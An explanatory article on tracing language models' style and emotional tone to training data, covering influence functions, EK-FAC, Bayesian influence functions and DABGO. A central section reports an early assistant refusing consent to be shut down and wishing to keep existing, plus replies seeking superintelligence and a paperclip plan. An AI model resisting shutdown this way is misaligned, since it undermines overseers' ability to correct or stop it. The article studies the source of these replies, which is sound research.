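# Tracing a language model's style and emotional tone to its training data

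## What it means to trace a style to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training data caused a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. Researchers have applied it to language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Much of that work concerns facts, and a smaller part concerns style and affective behaviour. Style means patterns of wording, syntax, punctuation, format and voice that can vary while the content stays the same. Affective behaviour means output that expresses or responds to emotion, such as warmth, flattery or distress. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

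Developers want such estimates so that they can remove the data that makes a model flatter its users. Writers whose books went into a training set may want credit or payment. A question closer to literary criticism is whether a model that conveys a character's grief through what she does with a coffee cup has learned a general rule of craft or absorbed many passages that do the same thing. These are all questions about causes, so a resemblance between the model's writing and a training text isn't enough to answer them. A model's sea stories may sound like Joseph Conrad because it trained on Conrad, because it trained on his imitators, or because the people who rated its drafts liked that style.

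### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages that use very different amounts of data, and style can enter at any stage. For OLMo 2, a model with public training data, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of text for the first stage, then 939,000 example responses, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 samples for reinforcement learning.

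In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Training slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. To predict the next word of a legal brief or a love letter well, a model has to reproduce its style as well as its content, so a base model can continue text in many styles but has no settled style of its own.

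The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example responses to prompts and learns to reproduce them, including their greetings and bullet points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the stages after pretraining, lists response style among the things that SFT teaches. Some researchers hold the superficial alignment hypothesis, that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) recounts critics' reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of further training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position, that the later stages add largely but not entirely stylistic patterns. Both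 sides accept that these stages change how a model writes, so the dispute matters less for the study of style than it seems. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that SFT mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Both methods strengthen whatever the better responses have in common, intended or not. In *Olmo 3*, a report on OLMo 2's successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) observe that the preferred response is usually the longer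 one and that models often become wordier as a result. For the conversational part of their data, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

Single words can spread the same way. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and the finished "Instruct" version continue scientific abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's, while the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct model had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the overused words. Over 4,039 ratings,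 people chose that abstract 52.4% of the time. The preference is real but slight, and nobody trained a model on these ratings, so it is still a hypothesis that such a preference led to the eighty-fold rise in "nuanced".

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This may give the model a fixed style even if the score has nothing to do with style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in several distinct formats, then applied RL with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Within one pass over the problems, nearly all the output of a 150-million-parameter model was in a single format. In one run, only 28% of answers were in that format at the start, while 62% were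 in another. A model pretrained on only the format that became dominant even settled on one kind of quotation mark in its code. The dominant format was usually the most accurate, but in one mixture a less accurate format took over and performance fell.

### Counterfactual influence

The claim that a document caused a habit has a testable meaning: had the developers trained the same model without that document, the habit would be weaker. Write $\theta^*$ for the parameters that result from training on all the data, $\theta^*_{-z}$ for the parameters that result from training again without example $z$, and $\phi(\theta)$ for any number that measures the behaviour, say the log-probability of a flattering reply. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

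$$\phi(\theta^*_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*).$$

A negative value means that the example supported the habit. (Many papers let $\phi$ be the model's loss, or prediction error, on a sample of output. Low loss means high probability, so the signs swap.) This difference is the example's counterfactual influence, and most attribution methods try to estimate it or something close to it.

Nobody directly measures the effect of a single document on a large model. Leave-one-out retraining would need a separate training run for every document, and the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Two runs on identical data also give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled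 Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often swamps the effect of a single example. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a toy training set of 1,024 text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, with one full model and 50 models that each lacked one example for each of 50 random seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) did recover the effect in a small network, but only by averaging over a very large number of runs.

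### The influence function

An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. It replaces removal with a gentler question: if example $z$ counted for slightly more in training, how would the behaviour change? Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes this as adding a copy of the example to the dataset. In the general form that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use, the answer is

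$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$, is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against this gradient to lower the loss, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

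$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A push from $z$ moves the parameters far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but barely moves them where it curves sharply, because a large move there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the push into the change it would cause in the parameters. The first factor, $\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)$, gives the rate at which the behaviour changes with each parameter. The product multiplies how far the example would move each parameter by how much the behaviour depends on that parameter, then sums the results over all parameters.

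The derivation is short, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it in full. At the minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $z$ and require that the gradient at the new minimum is zero too. Differentiating that condition gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*) = 0$, hence $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$, and the chain rule carries this shift over to $\phi$. Each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removal corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted effect of removal is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. (Papers that report the effect of removal print the formula without the minus sign.)

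Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the predicted number of dashes per page. It is fitted to 100 pages with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, where $x$ is the number of dashes on a page. The best fit is the average, here 2. One page has 12 dashes, so the gradient of its loss is $2 - 12 = -10$. The Hessian is 1, and if the behaviour of interest is $\theta$ itself, the gradient of that behaviour is also 1. The page's influence is therefore $+10$, and the formula predicts that removing the page lowers $\theta$ by $10/100$, to 1.9. Refitting on the other 99 pages gives 1.899.

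The derivation requires a true minimum and a Hessian with positive curvature in every direction, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that language models usually have neither. The standard fixes make the formula computable, but it then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations, the best known of which is EK-FAC.

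### Why a style is harder to trace than a fact

To trace the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, researchers can search the training data for the two names and list the documents that state it. A habit of style is harder to trace because it has no such names to search for and may appear in a large share of the training data.

Suppose that 10,000 similar documents open with the same phrase, and that a model's chance of opening a reply with it is $k/(k+100)$, where $k$ is the number of such documents in training. The formula is invented, but the shape of its curve, steep at first and then flat, is a reasonable guess for a habit that appears in many documents. With all 10,000 documents, the chance is 99.0%. Removing one lowers it by about 0.0001 percentage points. If two training runs on the same data differ by even 0.1 percentage points, that drop is a thousand times smaller than the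 noise. Removing half of the documents still leaves the chance at 98.0%, but removing all of them eliminates the habit. Testing the documents one at a time would therefore make each look irrelevant, even though together they cause the habit entirely.

Adding up the single effects does not correct the estimate, since in the example they sum to about 1 percentage point, while the true joint effect is 99. Yet summing is the standard way to score a group, as *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the formula keeping only first-order effects, which always add. They propose an extra term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the behaviour the same way. With this term, their estimates followed actual retraining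 more closely on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which used a modest image classifier. For linear regression, *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by an unlimited factor, or fall short of it when the members cancel out.

Substitution between whole groups is a worse problem. Suppose a model ends its letters on a sentimental note 90% of the time, and its training set contains 5,000 wedding speeches and 5,000 greeting-card verses, either of which is enough to teach the habit. Removing either group alone leaves the rate at 90%, but removing both lowers it to 2%. An investigator who removed one group at a time would find no effect from either and might conclude that neither matters, though together they account for 88 percentage points. No method that extrapolates from small changes in the weight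 given to training examples will do well here, because the rate doesn't begin to drop until most of both groups is gone.

Real models also seem to learn some constructions indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the resulting models could still handle the construction, apparently by learning from related ones. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiments, sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" ranked as influential for "the boy hurt himself". It is unsettled how far this indirect learning extends. Oba and colleagues, whom Sindlinger and colleagues also cite, planted invented words in training text and found that models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

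Redundancy also makes the rankings that attribution methods produce less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A stylistic habit, such as a fondness for rhetorical questions, appears in far more than 50 documents.

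Style is also hard to separate from topic. If nautical metaphors come mostly from sailing memoirs, a memoir may score high because it is about boats rather than because of its metaphors. One remedy is to score each training example against two texts that differ only in the feature of interest, then subtract one score from the other to remove the effect of what the texts share. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with minimal pairs of sentences, and for two of their four grammatical patterns the method didn't work properly without the subtraction. Such pairs are easy to write for a grammatical pattern, but it is much harder to paraphrase a passage so that only its voice changes.

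Tracing a style also requires choosing $\phi$. Kowal and colleagues argue that one output cannot represent a trait such as flattery, which has endless variants, and that a query with a single output tends to return training texts that share its wording. One can instead sum $\phi$ over many outputs, or replace it with a trait direction, meaning a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. Neither option provides correct answers for checking the resulting ranking of training texts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that open-ended text has no known correct source, and they read their own results as a sign that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages.

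This is a matter of degree, and some evidence points the other way. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten training sentences that each method ranked highest, up to 86% contained the target pattern for one grammatical construction (sentences like "there are few cars"), while at most 35% contained both halves of the target fact. But the patterns they chose depend on small, closed sets of words or on rare sentence types. A habit of overusing one particular word may well be easier to trace than a fact, but these results don't show that a tone of voice would be.

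### What can count as the source

Suppose a chatbot keeps telling people that their question is wonderful. The source of the habit could be a single document, although it seldom is for a common habit. It could be a group of documents, such as all the customer-service transcripts, which can be tested by retraining the model without them. It could also be a stage of training. Comparing the model before and after each stage shows when the habit appeared. This takes much less compute than retraining but doesn't identify what in that stage caused the habit.

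The source of a style could also be a reward signal. In that case there may be no document that contains the habit, only a score that rose whenever the model produced it, and the test is to change the score and rerun that training stage. Removing single items makes less sense here. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) stresses that when a learner generates its own data, changing one early item changes the data it generates later, so the counterfactual has to include all the later effects.

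The source of a style could also be another model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older example responses with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in much of the preference data, a large Qwen model wrote the better response and a small Qwen model wrote the worse one. If Olmo 3 has one of GPT-4.1's mannerisms, an attribution method could correctly identify the SFT examples it came from without showing that GPT-4.1 wrote them.

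Several of these answers can be true at once. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the small models learned a format from a group of pretraining documents whose solutions GPT-3.5 had written. The RL stage, which rewarded correct answers, then made that format dominant. Which of these counts as the source depends on what the person asking can change.

### Authorship identification

Tracing a model's style to its training data is easy to confuse with the older task of identifying the human author of a text. To find out who wrote an anonymous letter, an investigator compares its features, such as the frequencies of common small words, with those of writing by known candidates. Resemblance is legitimate evidence of authorship because people's writing habits persist from one text to the next.

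A model's output may have no human author to find, so the question is which data produced the habit. That data may not be the text the output most resembles. A classifier might label a model's paragraph as Dickens because it really does resemble his writing, even though the model learned the style from a mass of Victorian pastiche. Taking every novel by Dickens out of the training set would then change nothing. A training text can also push a model towards a habit without looking much like the result. For lack of a better option, Berdoz and colleagues use authorship in their work on literary style. They prompt a model with a sentence from a known book and assume that influential passages should resemble that book in style. This is a sensible stand-in, but it is still an assumption about causes, and the only way to test it is to train the model again without those passages.

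## A plea not to be shut down, traced in a 52-billion-parameter model

An early version of Anthropic's AI assistant received a message saying that an experiment was over and that its operators needed its consent to shut it down. The assistant refused. Its reply expressed a wish to "continue existing and learning", added that it enjoyed living, and repeated at the end that it did not want to be shut down. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the pretraining passages that made this reply more likely.

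Their study is now dated. It was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters (the previous record was an image model with 300 million). Its largest model had 52 billion, already far fewer than the leading models of 2023. But researchers still compare new methods with its way of approximating the Hessian.

The behaviour $\phi$ was the log-probability of the whole reply, given the message. Grosse and colleagues measured it in four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant built on a larger model, for which the calculation would have taken too much compute.

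### EK-FAC

For 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, too many for any computer to store. It may also have no inverse, because the loss is flat in some directions. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that a computer can invert in small pieces.

Grosse and colleagues first replace $H$ with a related matrix $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the parameters. $G$ never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal guarantees that it can be inverted. For a language model, each entry of $G$ is the average product of two parameters' gradients, so it measures how those gradients vary together.

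They then assume that gradients in different layers are unrelated, which sets most of $G$ to zero and leaves one block per layer. They also limit the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. This leaves out attention, which passes information between tokens.

One block is still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. But for a single token, the gradient of each weight is the product of the activation at its input and an error signal at its output. If activations and error signals are statistically independent, the block factors into two much smaller matrices:

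$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S.$$

$A$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and records how the input activations vary together, while $S$ is 4,000 by 4,000 and does the same for the error signals. The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Together the two matrices have only 17 million entries.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the "eigenvalue correction" partly makes up for it. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define 4 million perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures afresh how large the gradients are along each one. With the eigenvectors in $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ and the measured values in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse is

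$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top.$$

A program writes the reply's gradient in terms of the new directions, divides each component by its measured value plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

Retraining the model to check the influence estimates would have taken too much computation. Instead, Grosse and colleagues started from trained parameters and lowered the loss on one added example, while penalizing changes to the parameters or the model's other outputs. EK-FAC predicted the effects about as well as an older, much slower method, and better than comparing gradients without any Hessian. They ran this check on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, and left open how well it reflects real training. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions perform poorly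 on language models in most of the settings they tried (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024).

### Narrowing the search

Every candidate passage needs its own gradient, and calculating gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. As one shortcut, Grosse and colleagues selected 10,000 candidates for a query using TF-IDF, a search-engine score that counts the tokens two texts share and gives rare tokens more weight. TF-IDF takes little compute, but it can miss passages that resemble the reply only in theme.

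For most of their results they therefore scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. A passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they compressed the gradients of many queries, kept them in memory, and scored each passage against all of them at once. The scan still covered a fraction of the corpus, and they think they probably missed some passages more influential than those they found. They also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such scores were errors or real effects.

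### From shared words to shared themes

In the 810-million-parameter model, the passages that ranked highest for the shutdown reply shared wording with it, such as "continue existing" and "as long as", but had nothing to do with machines or survival. One was about Anglican clergy after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". Spam comments about cannabis oil ranked further down.

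In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The computer Hal tells its departing crew that it enjoys working with humans and asks why they can't stay. In the second passage, a man dying of thirst in the desert meets a snake. The top result of a separate TF-IDF search was a comic dialogue among the organs of a chronically ill person. Grosse and colleagues interpret all three as being about the desire to keep living or operating when an end is near.

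The full top ten is more mixed. Four passages feature a talking machine: a household assistant that refuses to unlock its owner's door, a visiting machine intelligence that answers questions online, a file of scripted chatbot replies, and Hal. In another, aliens consider whether to let humanity survive. But the list also includes a conversation between geometric shapes, a dispute over an unpaid truck, and a polemic about an American intelligence report. Some passages also still share wording with the reply. The alien passage contains "continue existing", the polemic has "dependence on the continuation of" where the reply has "depends on the continuation of", and a passage on abortion and organ donation contains "do not consent". Shared themes appeared in the larger model without fully replacing shared words.

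Translation gives cleaner evidence of the change. Grosse and colleagues translated the message and reply into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten highest-ranking English passages influenced the translated replies. The influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Overlapping words can hardly explain this, since English and Korean share few tokens.

The finding closest to style concerns comedy. After a user tricked the assistant into giving a false answer about Canada's prime minister, it wrote a mock biography of Justin Bieber in that office. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 50 passages all shared keywords with the reply, such as the name of the rock band Nickelback. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies. One imagined Scottish villages negotiating as sovereign states after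 Brexit, including one that trades peat for kimchi with North Korea. This suggests that the larger model had learned something about comic style itself. But much of the satire was also about politicians, so the shared topic may explain part of the result.

One model can show both kinds of resemblance. Grosse and colleagues took a reply in which the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent and "survive and thrive", and recalculated influence using only a third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers at a time. With the upper third, the top passage was management prose about organisations that "survive and thrive". With the middle third, it was an article about a robot that disables its own off switch so it can finish fetching coffee. Tracing a verbal habit might therefore produce a different ranking from tracing a tone, even for the same model and reply.

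### How far influence spreads

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But 1% of the millions of passages scanned is still tens of thousands, and none of them has much influence alone. The robot article scored 0.088 for the superintelligence reply. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, this means that adding one more copy of the article to the training data would make the reply about 9% more probable. A specific reply of several sentences is very improbable to begin with, so a 9% increase explains very little of how the model came to produce it. Anthropic concluded that the models were not reciting individual training examples.

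Grosse and colleagues tested whether the method could detect recitation, using six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. The highest-ranking training texts always contained the passage itself. The researchers found no comparable copying behind the assistant's ordinary replies.

### Word order

The scores depended strongly on the order of phrases in the training text. Grosse and colleagues wrote different training sentences stating an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Paraphrases kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. Putting the name first sharply reduced their influence, and deleting the description then made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, a text that followed each English sentence with its Mandarin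 translation scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing each pair lowered the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that the lower layers represent text the model has already read and the upper layers predict what comes next, so what the model learns about a name in one of these roles does not carry over to the other. If this also holds for dialogue, a story in which a machine begs for its life before anyone mentions the off switch would have a low influence score for the shutdown reply, however similar the emotion. The paper cautions that this is a result about influence functions, and that full training might still teach a model to generalise across word order.

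### From science fiction to role-play

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating, at a high level of abstraction, characters and behaviour described in its training text. Copying is unlikely, since even the TF-IDF search, which favours shared wording, found no near-identical sentences. If the reply had come from planning, with the model working out that a shutdown would frustrate its goals, they would have expected passages about complex plans to rank high, and they saw none. They call this weak evidence against planning, because the ability to plan might come from a great many examples, none of which ranks high on its own.

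The case for science fiction as the source has the same weakness. Ranking passages individually puts rare, distinctive sources above common ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 stories about talking machines each contribute 0.01 to the log-probability of the reply, and that a million ordinary scenes of people trying to stay alive each contribute 0.0001. The machine stories would fill the top of the list, but they would contribute 10 in total, compared with 100 from the ordinary scenes. (Adding up the scores is only an approximation.) The model might then have learned mainly that characters who face an end resist it, and only secondarily that fictional computers do.

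The content of the passages also weakens the link to role-play. Hal is sorry that the crew is leaving, but nobody in the excerpt has told it that it will be switched off. The man in the desert is at first resigned to dying. The scripted chatbot denies having emotions, whereas the assistant claimed to enjoy living. These texts resemble the reply more in subject than in stance. The evidence for role-play is better for two other replies, the one about superintelligence and a plan for making as many paperclips as possible. Their top passages were almost all articles on the dangers of powerful AI, and many of those for the paperclip plan discussed the thought experiment that the assistant was acting out.

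Because $\phi$ covered the whole reply, the ranking cannot separate the reply's emotional tone from its subject or from the refusal. Scoring each passage for a second reply, in which the assistant calmly consents, and subtracting that from its original score would pick out the passages that favour refusal in particular. Retraining one model without stories about machines and another without human survival stories would show which source matters more. Grosse and colleagues do not report either test.

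A larger limitation is that the ranking covers only the pretrained model. Grosse and colleagues state that their scores concern why the reply was in that model's "initial repertoire", not why the finished assistant gave it instead of another. A pretrained model can continue the same message with a refusal, consent or a joke. Fine-tuning may have made the refusal ten times more or less likely without changing the ranking. The ranking is reasonable evidence that, in a large pretrained model, such a reply draws on thematically related text, but it doesn't show that the assistant objected to a shutdown because of science fiction.

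### Bayesian influence functions

A newer method avoids the inverse Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, work first released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, consider a cloud of slightly different models instead of one. They start from the trained parameters $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step lowers the training loss a little, pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. Along the way they record the loss $\ell_z$ on a training example $z$ and the behaviour $\phi$. The influence is the negative covariance of the two:

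$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_z(w),\,\phi(w)\big).$$

If the reply becomes more probable whenever the loss on a passage falls, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive. In the one-parameter model of dashes per page, with 100 pages and no pull towards $w^*$, the sampled values of $\theta$ scatter around 2 with a variance of $1/100$. Near 2, the loss on the page with 12 dashes falls by about 10 for each unit that $\theta$ rises. The covariance is therefore $-0.1$ and the influence $+0.1$, which matches the earlier prediction that removing that page lowers $\theta$ from 2 to 1.9. In more complicated models the covariance also reflects the curved parts of the loss that the classical formula ignores.

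Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of the data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. It did about as well as EK-FAC. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters it did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the parameters of language models properly. For the largest models in their comparison of running times, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they scored only 400 passages against 18 queries. EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which is worthwhile when there are many queries. They also didn't test the predictions by retraining models of this size.

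In their ICLR slides, Kreer and colleagues give the method's limits as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the text that Grosse and colleagues scanned. The method can score single tokens against each other. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, much smaller than Grosse and colleagues' largest, it linked "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three", and "objectives" to "goals". These pairs share meaning rather than spelling, but a shared theme or tone is very different from a pair of synonyms. The scores also depend on how far the sampling may stray from the trained parameters, and Kreer and colleagues have no settled rule for choosing that distance.

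## Literary style traced to Project Gutenberg books

Unlike Grosse and colleagues, Berdoz and colleagues studied literary style, using a model small enough to retrain. They used the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and trained the model from scratch on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older books. This is a little over four times the length of Dickens's *Bleak House*. They split the text into 256-token passages, each overlapping the next by 128 tokens.

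For each author in the collection, the researchers took the first complete sentence from a stretch of text that the model had not trained on and had the model continue it. They then used their method, Data Attribution through Bidirectional Gradient Optimization (DABGO), to rank the training passages by their estimated influence on the generated passage.

### Two copies of the model

DABGO makes two copies of the trained model. One copy takes ten small training steps towards the generated passage, which makes that passage more probable. The other takes ten steps away from it, which makes it less probable. A program then computes the loss on every training passage under both copies. With $x$ for the generated passage, $z$ for a training passage, $\theta_-$ for the copy trained towards $x$ and $\theta_+$ for the copy trained away from it, the score of $z$ is

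$$|\,\ell(z,\theta_-) - \ell(z,\theta_+)\,|,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. Suppose the model has just written about a cavalry charge. A training passage about a siege might have a loss of 3.1 under one copy and 3.4 under the other, which gives a score of 0.3. A recipe for plum pudding might have a loss of 3.25 under the first and 3.26 under the second, so it ranks far lower.

Ten gradient steps on one passage could make a small model worse at predicting other text. To limit this, each step divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of how much the model's performance on the training data as a whole depends on that parameter. Parameters that matter a lot for other text therefore barely change.

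### The mirrored influence hypothesis

An influence function estimates how the generated passage would change if a training passage had been given more weight in training. DABGO reverses the roles and measures how a training passage's loss changes when the model trains on the generated one. Ko, Kang and colleagues proposed in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) that the two quantities are correlated. Reversing the roles limits the compute-intensive gradient calculations to the generated passage, although DABGO still has to run the whole training set through both copies of the model.

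For very small changes, the two quantities are equal. If $\phi$ is the loss on the generated passage, the influence formula multiplies the gradients of the two passages' losses, with the inverse Hessian between them. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so swapping the two passages leaves the value unchanged. In the one-parameter model of dashes per page, the best fit is 2. Suppose the generated page has 5 dashes. Giving extra weight $\epsilon$ to the training page with 12 dashes raises $\theta$ by $10\epsilon$. The loss on the generated page falls by 3 for each unit that $\theta$ rises, so it changes by $-30\epsilon$. Conversely, giving extra weight $\epsilon$ to the generated page raises $\theta$ by $3\epsilon$, and the loss on the 12-dash page falls by 10 per unit, so it also changes by $-30\epsilon$.

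Ko and colleagues also measured the correlation by retraining. For logistic regression on images, a simple model with almost no randomness in its training, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.998 for single images. For a small neural network it was between 0.86 and 0.98, but for groups of images, because noise hid the effect of single ones. DABGO's ten steps are a larger change than the proof covers, and Ko and colleagues leave the theory for larger changes open. A correlation measured on images is also only indirect evidence about prose.

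DABGO also ignores the sign of the change in loss. In the dash model, a training page with no dashes lowers $\theta$, which raises the loss on the generated 5-dash page by $6\epsilon$. An absolute value would still count that 6 as influence, so a DABGO ranking can include passages that made the generated text less likely.

### The tail-patch score

Berdoz and colleagues had no list of correct sources to compare their rankings with, so they measured whether the top passages could move the model. They took the $k$ highest-ranking passages, made one training step on them together, and recorded how much the probability of the generated passage changed as a share of its original value:

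$$\tau_k = \frac{|\,\pi_k(x) - \pi(x)\,|}{\pi(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability before the step and $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability after it. If a step on the top five passages raises the probability from $2 \times 10^{-150}$ to $5 \times 10^{-150}$, the tail-patch score is 150%. If the step lowers it to $1 \times 10^{-150}$, the score is 50%.

They compared DABGO with three other ways of ranking and with random choice. BM25 is a search-engine formula that works much like TF-IDF. Gecko is a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. TrackStar, like an influence function, compares gradients. The average scores on the Gutenberg model, in per cent, were:

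| Ranking | Top passage only | Top 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 98.3 | 470.7 |
| Gecko | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| BM25 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Random | 42.9 | 42.8 |

These large percentages reflect small changes per token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small changes compound. For a passage of 100 tokens, a rise of 470.7% means that each token became about 1.8% more probable on average. This probably helps to explain why random passages score about 43, since that takes a rise of less than half a per cent per token. Berdoz and colleagues trained a second model on Wikipedia abstracts. It generated much shorter texts, and random passages scored between 1.6 and 8.9.

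The score is harder to interpret because it counts changes in both directions. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so an average of 470.7 must include some large rises, and DABGO's top 20 clearly supported at least some of the generated passages. The averages below 100 could come from rises, falls or both. A single passage with a very high score can also raise the average when most scores are small.

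The claim that style has many sources rests on DABGO's advantage at 20 passages. If the model had learned what it needed from a single passage, adding 19 others to the step should dilute the effect. That is roughly what happened on the Wikipedia model, where DABGO's score fell from 133.8 for the top passage to 76.7 for the top 20. On the Gutenberg model, the score rose almost fivefold, probably because a joint step adds up what the passages have in common while their peculiarities partly cancel. The number of passages alone cannot explain the rise, because 20 random passages did no better than one.

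However, the passages may have something other than style in common. Gecko ranks texts by meaning, without using the model, and its score also doubled. At seven passages it scored higher than DABGO, by 291.4 to 235.6. Twenty battle scenes from one novel share a war, a narrator and a set of characters, and the effects of any of these could add up in the same way. The two models also differ in more than the contrast between style and fact, since the Wikipedia model had over a hundred times as much training text.

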